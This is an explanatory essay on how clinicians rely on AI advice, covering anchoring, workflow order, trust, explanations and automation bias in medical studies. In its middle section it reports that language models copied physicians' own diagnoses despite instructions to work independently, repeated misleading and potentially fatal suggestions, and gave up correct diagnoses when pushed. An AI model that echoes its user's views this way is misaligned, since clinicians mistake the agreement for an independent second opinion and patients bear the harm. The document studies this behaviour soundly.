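Anchoring happens when an answer people have already seen pulls their own judgement towards it. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people watch a rigged wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimate what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question. Unlike the wheel, an AI's rating carries information, so it may be sensible for a doctor to move towards it. She makes a mistake only if she moves further than the rating's record of accuracy justifies.

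Researchers often measure how much advice influences people by the "weight of advice", which is how far someone moves towards the advice, divided by the distance between the advice and their initial answer. If a pathologist first estimates that 20% of the cells in a sample are cancerous, the AI estimates 60%, and she settles on 40%, the weight is 0.5. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found an average weight of 0.51 in an experiment with pathology experts. This average alone doesn't show bias, because giving equal weight to an equally good adviser would produce about the same figure. More worryingly, the experts moved towards the advice whether it would improve their answer or make it worse. They also seemed to give it more weight under time pressure.

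An answer can also change what a clinician looks for. A doctor who has read "low risk" may ask whether the boy is drinking and playing, hear that he is, and stop there. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports eye-tracking evidence from July 2026 that radiologists fixed their eyes on a mammogram less often and for less time when the AI wrongly marked nothing. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the AI made this error on 14 of the 60 test mammograms. The radiologists' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% when it wrongly marked nothing. Because they had gathered less evidence, thinking harder about what they had seen would not have been enough to correct the error.

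The third loss is the record of what the clinician would have said on her own. The comparison of 1,571 skin lesions was possible only because the dermatologists made their diagnoses without the AI's advice. If they had seen its answers first, nobody could have counted the melanomas that only the dermatologists or only the AI detected. Likewise, a doctor who always reads the rating first won't know at the end of the winter how many of its errors she would have caught by herself.

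### Three orders of work

In an AI-first workflow, the nurse enters the boy's measurements and the doctor reads the AI's rating before she examines him. The rating may help her notice a problem she would have missed, but she never forms a judgement independent of it.

In a clinician-first workflow, the clinician examines the patient and records a judgement, such as "probably viral, but I am uneasy", before opening the AI's rating. She then keeps her judgement or changes it. Radiologists call this the second-reader approach. *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* says that many approved imaging products use it, and contrasts it with concurrent reading, where the radiologist sees the AI's results while reading the image. A clinician who answers first may defend her judgement because she has already committed to it.

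A third option is to show the rating only when the doctor asks for it or only when it conflicts with her judgement. If she has to ask, her view stays independent, but she gets no check when she feels sure. The Dutch heart specialists who expected to open their tool only when uncertain would have had this problem. If the software silently compares the two answers and alerts her to conflicts, it can also catch mistakes she feels sure about. With the 90% AI from the earlier calculation, it would interrupt her for only 260 patients in 1,000. But she will soon learn that silence means agreement, and she may find that reassuring even when both answers are wrong.

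### Seventy physicians and a customised GPT-4

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the AI-first and clinician-first orders in a randomised trial. The preprint came out in June 2025, and *npj Digital Medicine* published the final version in 2026 as *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Seventy American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, spent an hour on up to six written cases describing real patients. For each case they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. Physicians who did not know where an answer came from marked it on a 19-point scale.

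The researchers instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its diagnoses with the physician's and criticise both. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted in the case and read the AI's analysis before answering. In the clinician-first group, 43 physicians answered using conventional resources such as Google or PubMed, pasted the case and their answers into GPT-4, and then kept or revised their answers. The two groups completed 254 cases in total.

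| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
| Clinician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then clinician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both versions of the paper give the AI's score alone as 90% in the abstract and 87% in the results. The discussion gives a median of 89.5%, so the 90% may be that median rounded. Both figures come from only 30 AI responses, and the AI alone did not score significantly higher than the physicians who used it.

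The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was large enough to detect only a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16). That part of the test was worth four marks, so the advantage was about a third of a mark. The statistical test that Everett and colleagues describe for this comparison appears to treat every case as independent, although each physician contributed several. This would make the result look more certain than it is. They call the trial exploratory.

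Even if the AI-first advantage is real, anchoring may explain it. The AI scored higher than the unaided physicians, so any pull towards its answers would have improved theirs on average. The result might reverse with a weaker AI, or on cases that a strong one gets wrong.

The 75% in the table is the average score for the clinician-first group's first answers. The same physicians averaged 82% after they consulted the AI, and some of that rise may have come just from taking a second look. Their marks for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Nobody can make the same count for the AI-first group, because those physicians never recorded an unaided answer.

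In the 2024 trial with the same cases, ordinary GPT-4 had hardly helped physicians. Everett and colleagues credit their customised system with the improvement. But 32% of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one, so experience with AI may explain part of the improvement. The physicians in 2024 may also have clung to their first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that nobody has tested this explanation.

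### When the AI's view depends on the clinician's

The clinician-first order was supposed to give each physician an independent second opinion. GPT-4 had instructions to complete its own analysis "BEFORE making any consideration of the physician's input". But it appeared not to be doing so in the transcripts, so the researchers compared 29 cases from each group to check.

The AI's list of possible diagnoses included all three of a physician's initial diagnoses in 1 of 29 cases (3%) when it had seen only the case, and in 14 of 29 (48%) when it had also seen the physician's answers. For next steps, complete overlap rose from 24% to 52%. The researchers decided on this comparison after the trial and the sample was small, but the difference in diagnoses is hard to attribute to chance.

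A language model generates its answer from everything in the input, including any part it has been told to ignore. Everett and colleagues also point to training that rewards the answers people prefer, since people tend to prefer agreement. A physician who finds all her ideas on the AI's list may think a second expert has confirmed them, when the AI has partly copied them from her. Under Kempt and Nagel's rule, she could then go ahead without asking a colleague.

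Several of the same researchers studied this more thoroughly in a follow-up, *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026). They gave 61 published hospital cases to eight language models in 21 configurations. Each configuration analysed a case alone, then with an expert's reasoning, and then with reasoning that omitted the correct diagnosis.

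The expert's reasoning made the models 20.4 percentage points more likely to include the correct diagnosis, though some of this was copying, because the expert had listed it. The misleading reasoning made them 5.4 points less likely to include it on average, but the drop varied from 29.8 points for GPT-4o to none for one version of Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the misleading next steps that clinicians had judged potentially fatal. RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* describes a related test from 2026, in which researchers added a confident, expert-like statement or a prominent but misleading fact to radiology questions.

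When the researchers put a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" before the clinician's input, the three models they tested recovered most or all of the lost accuracy. A doctor who presents a hunch to an AI as a firm diagnosis may therefore get a worse second opinion than one who says how unsure she is.

Models that resisted a mistaken clinician also tended to resist a correct one. In another part of the study, a simulated clinician argued with the model about its diagnosis. GPT-4o accepted every correction of a wrong diagnosis, but also gave up a correct diagnosis 97% of the time when the clinician argued for a plausible alternative. GPT-5 with extended reasoning gave up a correct diagnosis only 6% or 7% of the time, but accepted a correction only about 27% of the time. Newer models have replaced those in the study, so a hospital would have to test the model it uses.

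For models that conform easily, Lopez and colleagues advise clinicians to get the AI's answer before they enter their own reasoning. Clinicians can do this and still decide first if they don't read the answer until they have formed their own judgement.

### Keeping both sides blind

In the feverish boy's case, the nurse could enter his measurements, and the software would store a rating that nobody could open yet. The doctor would examine him and record the diagnosis she thinks most likely, how sure she is, and whether she has a gut feeling that something is wrong. The system would then lock both answers against changes and display them together. The doctor could reconsider, question the AI if it is a chatbot, and record a final decision with her reasons.

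Radiologists already work this way with each other. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a second radiologist read each mammogram without knowing what the first had decided, and two radiologists then discussed any that either reader had flagged. *Diagnostic Teammate*, an anonymous web demonstration inspired by the Everett trial, applies the idea to AI. It sends the case to the model without the clinician's opinion and combines the two analyses only after both are complete. The model therefore cannot copy the clinician's opinion, and the design doesn't depend on instructing the model to ignore it. The demonstration doesn't show that patients would benefit.

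Hiding the doctor's opinion from the AI completely is difficult if the AI needs more than a few numbers. A doctor who types the case summary herself may reveal her opinion through the facts she includes, or by writing "lethargic" where a colleague would write "tired". If the AI reads the boy's health record, the record may show that she has just ordered a test for meningitis. The Everett trial avoided this problem because the physicians all pasted in the same prepared text. The fever software avoids it too, because the nurse enters the five measurements, but those are the only information it has about the boy.

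### What happens when radiologists answer first

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a suggestion that using AI more safely may require radiologists to read the image without it first. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had already tried this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start. The other eight made provisional diagnoses before seeing the AI's answers, and could then revise them.

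The AI marked a finding with a red triangle if its confidence was at least 60%. Findings just above and just below that level should look much alike, so a sudden jump in diagnoses at 60% suggests that the radiologists were responding to the triangle. The jump was 24 percentage points for those who saw the triangles from the start and 11 for those who answered first, so seeing the AI's answers early seems to have influenced the radiologists. But the order made very little difference for findings that needed urgent care, perhaps because the radiologists looked at those more carefully anyway.

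Answering first kept the radiologists so independent that they made little use of the AI. They changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, and about 95% of their disagreements with the AI remained. Judged against the majority opinion of at least ten other radiologists, they were right on about 90% of the findings and the AI on about 94%. Since a finding is either present or absent, one side must be right in each disagreement. The published percentages imply that the AI was right in about two-thirds of the disagreements that remained.

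The radiologists who saw the AI's answers from the start may have taken disagreement more seriously. When they identified a finding the AI had not marked, they said they would consult a colleague 11% of the time, compared with 6% for those who answered first. They also rated the AI's help as useful for 36% of the images, compared with 17% for the other group.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) found similar persistence in time-critical decisions about blood transfusion and brain surgery. Participants could answer before the AI's recommendation appeared. When the recommendation was wrong, they kept 29 correct early answers and changed only two answers to a wrong one. When it was right, it led them to correct 15 wrong answers, but they kept another 51 wrong early answers. One participant said the recommendation was mostly "confirming what I planned already".

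### Making people commit themselves

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested whether a small obstacle would make people think before they followed an AI. The 199 participants were online workers, not clinicians. They looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see them.

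When the AI was wrong, participants picked the right ingredient only 8% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately, 27% if they faced one of the three obstacles, and 49% if they had no AI. The obstacles therefore removed less than half of the harm done by bad advice, and all three worked about equally well.

Across all the meals, the obstacles made no difference. Participants picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with them and 56% without. If they did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right. Judging by the averages, their accuracy when it was right fell from about 72% to 67%. Participants also gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that best protected them against bad advice. If a hospital introduced such a design, its staff might enter whatever answer was quickest just to get past the first step.

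### The cost in time

Answering before seeing the AI's answer may not add much time. In the Everett trial, physicians spent an average of 688 seconds on a case when they answered first and 631 seconds when the AI did. This 57-second difference could be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds when the researchers left out six physicians who had not followed the instructions. Fogliato and colleagues found no real difference in time between their groups.

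The larger drawback may be losing the time that AI would otherwise save. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that AI cut the average time for reading a brain scan from 179 to 136 seconds. A radiologist who first read each scan alone would lose those 43 seconds, or about 36 minutes over 50 scans, before looking at the AI's answer.

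AI does not always save time. *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* found that AI increased a junior radiologist's time per scan from 107 to 122 seconds and a senior radiologist's from 89 to 103. *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI*, a study of liver scans, found that AI saved eight seconds when radiologists had to report every lesion, but only one second when they reported just the suspicious ones.

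The boy's doctor has to examine him anyway, so she would lose very little by looking at the AI's rating only afterwards. She could record a gut feeling in seconds, as the Flemish doctors did at the end of each consultation.

### When the AI is usually right

Fogliato and colleagues also reported accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong, using the findings on which they expected radiologists to agree most. When the AI was right, radiologists who saw its answers from the start were 96% accurate, compared with 94% for those who answered first. When the AI was wrong, they were 62% accurate, compared with 66%. Given this two-point gain and four-point loss, showing the AI's answers from the start produces more correct answers overall if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time, assuming all mistakes are equally bad.

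Mistakes are seldom equally bad. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that testing an infected child does 99 times as much good as testing a healthy one does harm. The AI would then have to be right more than 99.5% of the time for seeing its answer first to do more good than harm. The fever software's low ratings are right 99.5% of the time, so the two orders would be equally good. These figures come from a few radiologists looking at pictures of dogs, and the four-point loss is within the margin of error, so they cannot settle what a children's clinic should do. But they show why answering first could protect a clinician's independence without improving her decisions on average. No study described here has shown that answering first improves decisions when the AI is usually right.

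The best way to compare workflows is to have radiologists read the same cases under each one, as an interview published by AJMC (2026) recommends. To apply to the boy's doctor, a trial would also need real patients, because everyone in these experiments worked from text or images. It would also need to record the doctor's unease before she saw the rating.

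## What makes clinicians feel that an AI's advice can be trusted

Suppose the boy's doctor examines him and records her unease before opening the AI's low rating. She still has to decide how far to trust it. She may find it convincing, but research suggests that accuracy is only one source of that impression, and sometimes a minor one.

### Analysis, analogy and affect

In *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review that much later work on AI builds on, John Lee and Katrina See describe three ways people come to trust a machine. A doctor trusts the fever software through analysis when she has looked at how often its ratings proved right, or at how it arrives at them. She trusts it through analogy when it resembles things she already trusts, such as other products that a regulator has approved or her colleagues recommend. She trusts it through affect when its ratings are what she expects and she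 feels at ease using it, until one bad mistake makes her nervous about all of its ratings.

Trust based on analysis depends on evidence about the particular system, and assessing that evidence takes time, data and some knowledge of statistics. Trust based on analogy depends on reputation, so it is only as good as the judgement of the regulator or colleagues. Trust based on affect depends on the experience of using the system, including its layout, its tone and any mistakes the doctor hears about. Lee and See expected people to rely more on analogy and affect when they lack the time or attention for analysis, as clinicians often do.

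Feelings are a poorer guide to whether advice can be trusted when it comes from a large language model, because these models write fluently whether or not they are right. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, cite research in which people found well-organised, fluent answers more trustworthy whether or not they were true. People also trusted answers with references more, even when the references were invented. In their own survey of 187 users of these models, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, 31% reported a significant loss of trust because of false answers. Some of these users seem to have lost trust during the survey, when they saw an example of a false answer, which showed them that such errors happen but not how often.

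Lee and See also say that trust has poor resolution when a large difference in how well machines perform makes only a small difference to how much people trust them.

### A familiar screen against a stated accuracy

A 2026 vignette study of 275 Spanish health professionals seems to show poor resolution. In a vignette study, people rate short descriptions that differ in a few chosen features. If the features vary independently, researchers can estimate how much each one changes the ratings. In the Spanish study, which used 16 descriptions, the estimated effect on trust was 0.71 for a familiar interface, 0.64 for team consensus and 0.63 for explainability, but only 0.10 for the system's stated accuracy.

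On these figures, a familiar-looking screen raised trust about seven times as much as a better accuracy figure. But the size of an effect in a vignette study depends on how much the versions differ. A system described as 95% accurate may not sound very different from one described as 90% accurate, although it makes half as many mistakes. The professionals could also have had good reasons to discount the accuracy figure. A program can be right 98% of the time and still miss every serious infection, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether a system is useful, and a stated accuracy may be wrong if no one has checked it.

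The professionals were also rating systems they had only read about. A nurse could rate a familiar-looking system highly and still overrule it the first time it classified a grey, silent child as low risk. The study shows what makes a described system sound trustworthy, which could influence what a hospital buys, but not whether clinicians would follow its advice when they shouldn't.

Clinicians give a different answer when researchers ask them directly. Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez, in *Towards HCXAI*, interviewed six health professionals and surveyed 41, who ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as reasons for trust. The professionals interviewed for *The Challenges of AI Applications in Health Care* treated accuracy and reliability as the core prerequisites. The answers may differ because people tell an interviewer what they think ought to matter, rather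 than what sways their ratings. The two kinds of study also cover different things, since clinical validation means testing a system on patients, while a stated accuracy is only a number in a description.

Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026) reports that accuracy mattered more to American adults than any other attribute, and that they preferred systems that performed at least as well as medical specialists. "As good as a specialist" is much easier to grasp than a percentage, so the way researchers describe accuracy may explain part of the difference from the Spanish result.

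A nurse who is familiar with an interface is less likely to misread the risk it shows. But a hospital can put a new model behind the same screen, and her trust in the old model will carry over to one she knows nothing about. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) compared a chat assistant with a conventional dashboard, and at least one participant confused the chatbot with the separate model that made the predictions. Someone who makes this mistake may trust a prediction because the chatbot explains it well.

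Clinicians can also become familiar with an AI faster than they gather evidence of its reliability. A participant in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), a study of software for planning shifts, already felt a little more confident "by the third time". Three uses are enough to learn the interface but provide little evidence of whether the advice is reliable. An earlier Spanish survey, *Perceptions of health care perceptions regarding trust in medical artificial intelligence*, found that professionals who were more familiar with the technology trusted medical AI more, but people who already trust a technology may also be more likely to become familiar with it.

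### When colleagues' approval is evidence

Team consensus had nearly as large an effect as a familiar interface in the 2026 study, and it can be much better evidence. A colleague might tell the boy's doctor that the software underestimates how ill children are if their parents gave them paracetamol in the car, because their temperature has come down by the time the nurse takes it. The doctor can check this reason, and it applies only to some children. A colleague who says only that everyone on the ward likes the software gives her very little evidence about whether to trust it.

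Colleagues can also pool their results. One doctor's 200 low ratings are too few to show whether the software is wrong twice as often as its makers claim. If five doctors follow up 1,000 low ratings between them, they should find about five missed infections at the claimed rate and ten at twice that rate. The chance of finding five or fewer at the higher rate is about 7%. This comparison works only if the doctors find out what happened to every child, including those who end up at another hospital.

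The doctor's colleagues must also have formed their opinions independently. If one respected consultant likes the software and four others follow her lead, the doctor has in effect heard only one opinion. She can test a consensus by asking whether her colleagues would have approved of a bad system too. Suppose staff on nine wards in ten would approve of a good system, and staff on eight in ten would approve of a bad one, because both save time and look professional. Their approval then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.1, and should hardly change her mind.

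Agreement among colleagues about the patient raises the same problem. When two colleagues think the boy looks well, the doctor has good reason to worry less only if they examined him before reading the rating.

### What explanations do to trust and accuracy

The Spanish professionals trusted systems more when they were described as explainable. A common kind of explanation in radiology is the heat map, which colours the parts of an X-ray that most affected the AI's answer. To make one, software can cover a small patch of the image, run the model again and record how much the estimated probability of pneumonia changes. It repeats this across the image and uses red for the patches that changed the estimate most. If the red area lies over a cloudy part of the lung, the doctor can look there and judge for herself. If it lies over a metal marker in the corner, the model has probably learned something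 about the hospital's X-ray machines rather than pneumonia.

A heat map shows which areas of an image influenced the model's output, but not what in those areas influenced it. The same red area could be due to an infection, an old scar or a tube. A doctor who expects pneumonia may take the heat map as confirmation in all three cases.

Marks on an X-ray help some doctors when the advice is right. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) had 222 doctors diagnose patients from a short history, a chest X-ray and written advice. Some of the X-rays had marks showing where the problem was. The marks improved the accuracy of emergency and internal-medicine doctors by 5.7%, and these doctors rated advice that came with marks about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale. Radiologists improved by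 3.4%, which could be due to chance.

All the advice in that experiment was correct, so finding it more convincing could only help a doctor, and the results can't show whether marks help doctors tell right advice from wrong. According to the abstract, the doctors rated advice labelled as coming from an AI higher than advice labelled as a radiologist's, but the difference in the paper's own analysis is 0.03 points, which is no evidence of a preference.

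*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies in which clinicians used AI advice. Of the 13 that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations were more likely to lower performance when the AI was wrong, because clinicians accepted its bad advice more often.

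According to the review's abstract, explanations increased clinicians' trust, but the findings it counts are mixed. Of ten studies that measured trust or similar attitudes, four found an increase, three a decrease and three no effect. In two of the studies that found a decrease, the explanations accompanied wrong advice, so clinicians were right to trust it less. These findings may differ from those of the Spanish vignettes because the idea of a system that explains itself is attractive, whereas a real explanation can turn out to be unhelpful or obviously wrong.

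This count gives only a rough picture. A study that found no effect may have been too small to detect one, and the 13 studies used different kinds of explanation. Only two of the 45 took place in real clinics, and in 12 the researchers made up the AI's advice. The review does show that nobody can assume an explanation will improve a clinician's decisions.

Clinicians' opinion of an explanation is not a good measure of its value either. One study in the review found that experts who thought the explanations useful performed worse with them. In the sepsis study described earlier, the way Sivaraman and colleagues displayed the AI's advice affected how confident clinicians felt, and seeing the AI and its explanations made cases seem harder. This added difficulty may have been a good sign if the clinicians had noticed complications they would otherwise have missed.

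Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested heat maps more severely by using deliberately biased models. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, they gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the diagnoses. A standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps. A biased model, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps. The biased models' heat maps highlighted parts of the X-ray that had no bearing on the diagnosis, which should have warned the clinicians, but accuracy still fell by 9.1 points when they were shown. The difference of about two points between these falls could easily be due to chance (interval −2.7 to 7.2).

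These were models and heat maps from 2023, and many of the clinicians did not know that an AI could be biased in this way. Current systems can explain their output in ordinary language, but this may make the problem worse. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 healthcare practitioners assessed chest X-rays with an AI's help. Written explanations led them to rely too much on the AI, though less so when a heat map accompanied the text. A paragraph that describes "a subtle opacity at the left base" sounds like a colleague's report, and a busy reader may not check that the opacity is there on the image.

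### Examining the AI's reasons

These experiments seem to cast doubt on a philosophical argument for explanations. *Critical Engagement* (Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu, 2026) argues that a transparent AI lets clinicians treat its advice much as they would treat a colleague's argument. A clinician can find out why the model made a recommendation, consider whether those reasons are sound, and keep or change her own view accordingly. Over time she may also learn things that make her a better doctor.

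In their example, a doctor decides on one treatment and then consults an AI, which recommends another. She sees that the patient's ethnicity contributed to the recommendation. When she looks into this, she learns that people of that ethnicity more often have a genetic disposition to a disease she had overlooked, and she changes her mind. If she had deferred to an opaque model, she would have chosen the same treatment without learning about the disease.

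Lim and colleagues also imagine the opposite case, in which a very good model wrongly links a condition to the patient's ethnicity and the doctor spots the mistake. The explanation could be identical in both cases, so to tell them apart the doctor must already know whether the link is real or look it up. An explanation therefore helps her catch an error only if she can judge the reason it gives. This may be why explanations so often fail in experiments. A clinician who can't check a plausible reason will tend to find the advice more convincing, whether it is right or wrong.

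The experiments don't refute the argument, however. Lim and colleagues count an added explanation as transparent only if it closely matches how the model really works, and many heat maps may not meet that standard. They accept that perhaps no explanation of a powerful model can meet it, or that any explanation that did would be too complicated to understand. They also claim only that transparency is one benefit to weigh against others, such as accuracy. And an hour-long experiment can't show whether a doctor learns from such explanations over several years.

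Most of the studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues also gave clinicians little information of their own to weigh against the AI's advice. Twenty-nine of the 45 used images or video and 12 used written cases, so the clinicians often had no patient to examine or question. The boy's doctor is better placed. Suppose the fever software adds up points for his five measurements and shows her the points for each. She sees that his normal temperature lowered his rating the most, and remembers that his mother gave him paracetamol an hour ago. She also sees that none of the points are for his appearance. She still doesn't know how ill he is, but she knows that the rating leaves out two things that could matter.

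Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied how people use intuition when they read explanations of an AI's predictions. They asked participants to think aloud during two non-medical prediction tasks, one using tables of facts and the other short texts. Some explanations listed the features that counted most towards the AI's prediction. Others showed similar examples, with the AI's predictions for them and the correct answers.

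The participants drew on intuitions about the right answer, which features should matter, and where the AI was likely to fail. The boy's doctor could likewise feel that he is ill, that a normal pulse shouldn't count for much, or that the software is unreliable with toddlers. Any of these feelings might lead her to overrule the software.

Lists of features did not improve decisions compared with having no AI, and they led participants to follow wrong predictions too often. Examples reduced this problem, and participants who saw them did better. This may be because nearly any list of medical features includes some that sound relevant, so it seldom gives a doctor a reason to doubt the answer. Seeing that the software was wrong about three of the last five children like her patient does give her a reason, even if she doesn't know why it went wrong.

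### Accuracy, confidence and similar cases

A hospital could tell clinicians how reliable an AI is without explaining the AI's reasoning. It could state the AI's overall accuracy, show how confident the AI is about each patient, or report how often it has been right about similar patients. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) compared these options in *Beyond Predictions*, a study of 272 American adults recruited online, who were not clinicians.

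The participants guessed whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year, using facts such as age, education and hours of work. After ten practice guesses, they made 40 that counted towards a bonus. Most of them received suggestions from an AI that got 32 of the 40 right. One group saw only the suggestions. Others also saw the AI's overall accuracy of 80%, its confidence in each suggestion, or its accuracy for similar people.

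To produce this last figure, Behzad and colleagues trained a second, simpler model on the AI's mistakes. This model sorted people into groups by their characteristics, and the researchers worked out how often the AI had been right about each group. They chose the AI's eight wrong suggestions so that its confidence and its record for the person's group were both suitably low in four cases and both misleadingly high in the other four.

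People without AI were right 78.0% of the time. Those who saw only the AI's suggestions scored 79.0%, and those who also knew its overall accuracy scored 79.6%. Neither group did significantly better than people without AI. Those who saw the AI's confidence scored 82.5%, and those who saw its record with similar people scored 81.5%, both significant improvements. But the researchers recruited the group without AI separately, so differences between the people in the groups may have affected the comparison.

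Splitting the results by whether the AI was right shows why overall accuracy helped so little. The table gives the odds that people followed the AI, relative to those who saw only its suggestions, so a figure of 2 means twice the odds.

| | Overall accuracy | AI's confidence | Record with similar people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 1.32 | 2.06 | 2.23 |
| AI wrong, confidence and record low | 1.38 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
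| AI wrong, confidence and record high | 1.31 | 2.79 | 1.88 |

Knowing the AI's overall accuracy raised people's trust without making them more selective. They were about a third more inclined to follow its suggestions, whether right or wrong, although the increases for wrong suggestions could be due to chance. Knowing the AI's confidence or its record helped people accept good suggestions and reject bad ones that came with a low figure. But a high figure of either kind made people more likely to follow a wrong suggestion.

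Several of the same researchers have since presented to doctors what appears to be the same study. Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) say in the abstract of *Beyond Confidence Scores* that information about similar cases was what helped, and was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results support neither claim as it stands. The AI's confidence improved scores at least as much as its record did. When the AI was wrong but confident, people who saw its record followed it more often than those who saw no such information, and less often than those who saw its confidence, though the latter difference was not statistically significant.

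The people who guessed incomes online also differ from clinicians in that they learned after every guess whether they had been right, so they could find out how far to trust the figures. The boy's doctor may wait days to find out, or never find out. A little evidence comes from clinicians. Jackson and colleagues describe one study in which showing the AI's certainty improved diagnoses overall but made them worse when the AI was highly certain, possibly because clinicians then stopped questioning it.

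A confidence figure is useful only if the AI is right more often when the figure is higher. This was true in the German melanoma study, but a hospital would have to check it with its own patients, because a model can give wrong answers with high confidence for kinds of patients who were rare in its training data.

A record with similar patients has the advantage of coming from real outcomes. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 children whom the fever software rates as low risk have an unusually fast pulse for their temperature, and that three of the five missed infections are among those 100. The risk for a child rated low risk is then 3% with such a pulse and about 0.2% without it. If the boy's pulse is unusually fast for his temperature, the software's record gives the doctor a reason to order the blood test, since 3% is above the 1% threshold used earlier.

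This figure would be very imprecise. With three infections among 100 children, the true risk could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to over 8%. If the hospital compared the boy only with children who matched him more closely, it might find ten children and no infections, and learn almost nothing. It would therefore have to pool records from many clinics or include children who are less similar to him.

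The software can also group children only by the information it has on record. If the doctor is uneasy because of how the boy looks, grouping him by his five measurements will mix him with children who looked well, unless the hospital also records doctors' unease.

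## Whether clinicians notice when the AI is wrong

Even if the boy's doctor knew which kinds of children the fever software tends to get wrong, she would still have to notice for herself if it was wrong about him, with a low rating on the screen. Clinicians sometimes accept a machine's wrong advice even though they have the evidence to reject it, which psychologists call automation bias. Researchers measure it by giving clinicians some deliberately wrong advice among the correct advice and counting how often they follow the wrong advice.

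### Counting changes of mind

In the most informative experiments, a clinician answers alone, sees the AI's advice and then gives a final answer. The researchers know the correct answers, so they can calculate two rates. Correct switching is how often the clinician changes to the AI's answer when she was wrong at first and the AI was right. Correct keeping is how often she keeps her own answer when she was right at first and the AI was wrong. Her reliance is fully appropriate if both rates are 100%.

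Suppose the boy's doctor and an AI judge a long series of children. Only the AI is right about 20 of them, and the doctor switches to its answer for 14 (70%). Only the doctor is right about another ten, and she keeps her answer for four (40%). She gains 14 correct answers and loses six, so she gets eight more children right than she would have alone. A hospital that looked only at her total would see the improvement but not the six correct answers she gave up for the AI's wrong ones.

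She would also have done better by following the AI every time, which would have gained her 20 correct answers and lost her ten. She rejected its advice a little more often when it was wrong (40%) than when it was right (30%), but with these numbers, overruling the AI improves her score only if she rejects wrong advice at more than twice the rate she rejects right advice.

Both rates are necessary, because a doctor who never changes her mind will keep all her correct answers without noticing anything about the AI. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) found something close to this when they tested 223 dermatologists for *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. Each dermatologist rated 24 pictures of skin lesions on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), then saw the AI's suggestion and could move the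 slider again. The researchers told the participants that the AI was 80% accurate and made it wrong on five randomly chosen pictures.

| First answer and AI's advice | Cases | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI right | 1,384 | 139 (10%) |
| Only the dermatologist right | 569 | 487 (86%) |
| Both right | 2,853 | 2,847 (99.8%) |
| Both wrong | 546 | 3 (0.5%) |

The dermatologists kept 86% of their correct answers when the AI wrongly disagreed, but they kept an even larger share of their wrong answers, 90%, when the AI was right. Their accuracy rose from 64% to 65%, but would have reached 79% if they had always followed the AI.

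The scoring may explain that last comparison. Küper and colleagues counted any answer between 41 and 60 as wrong. A dermatologist who had put a malignant lesion at 65 therefore became wrong by moving five points towards bad advice, whereas one who had put it at 30 had to move 31 points towards good advice to become correct. The dermatologists did move the slider slightly farther in response to right advice than to wrong advice.

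Those who trusted the AI more were more likely to switch their judgement when switching was correct, but less likely to keep it when keeping it was correct. Trust made them more willing to follow advice in general, but no better at telling which advice to follow.

### How much wrong advice gets through

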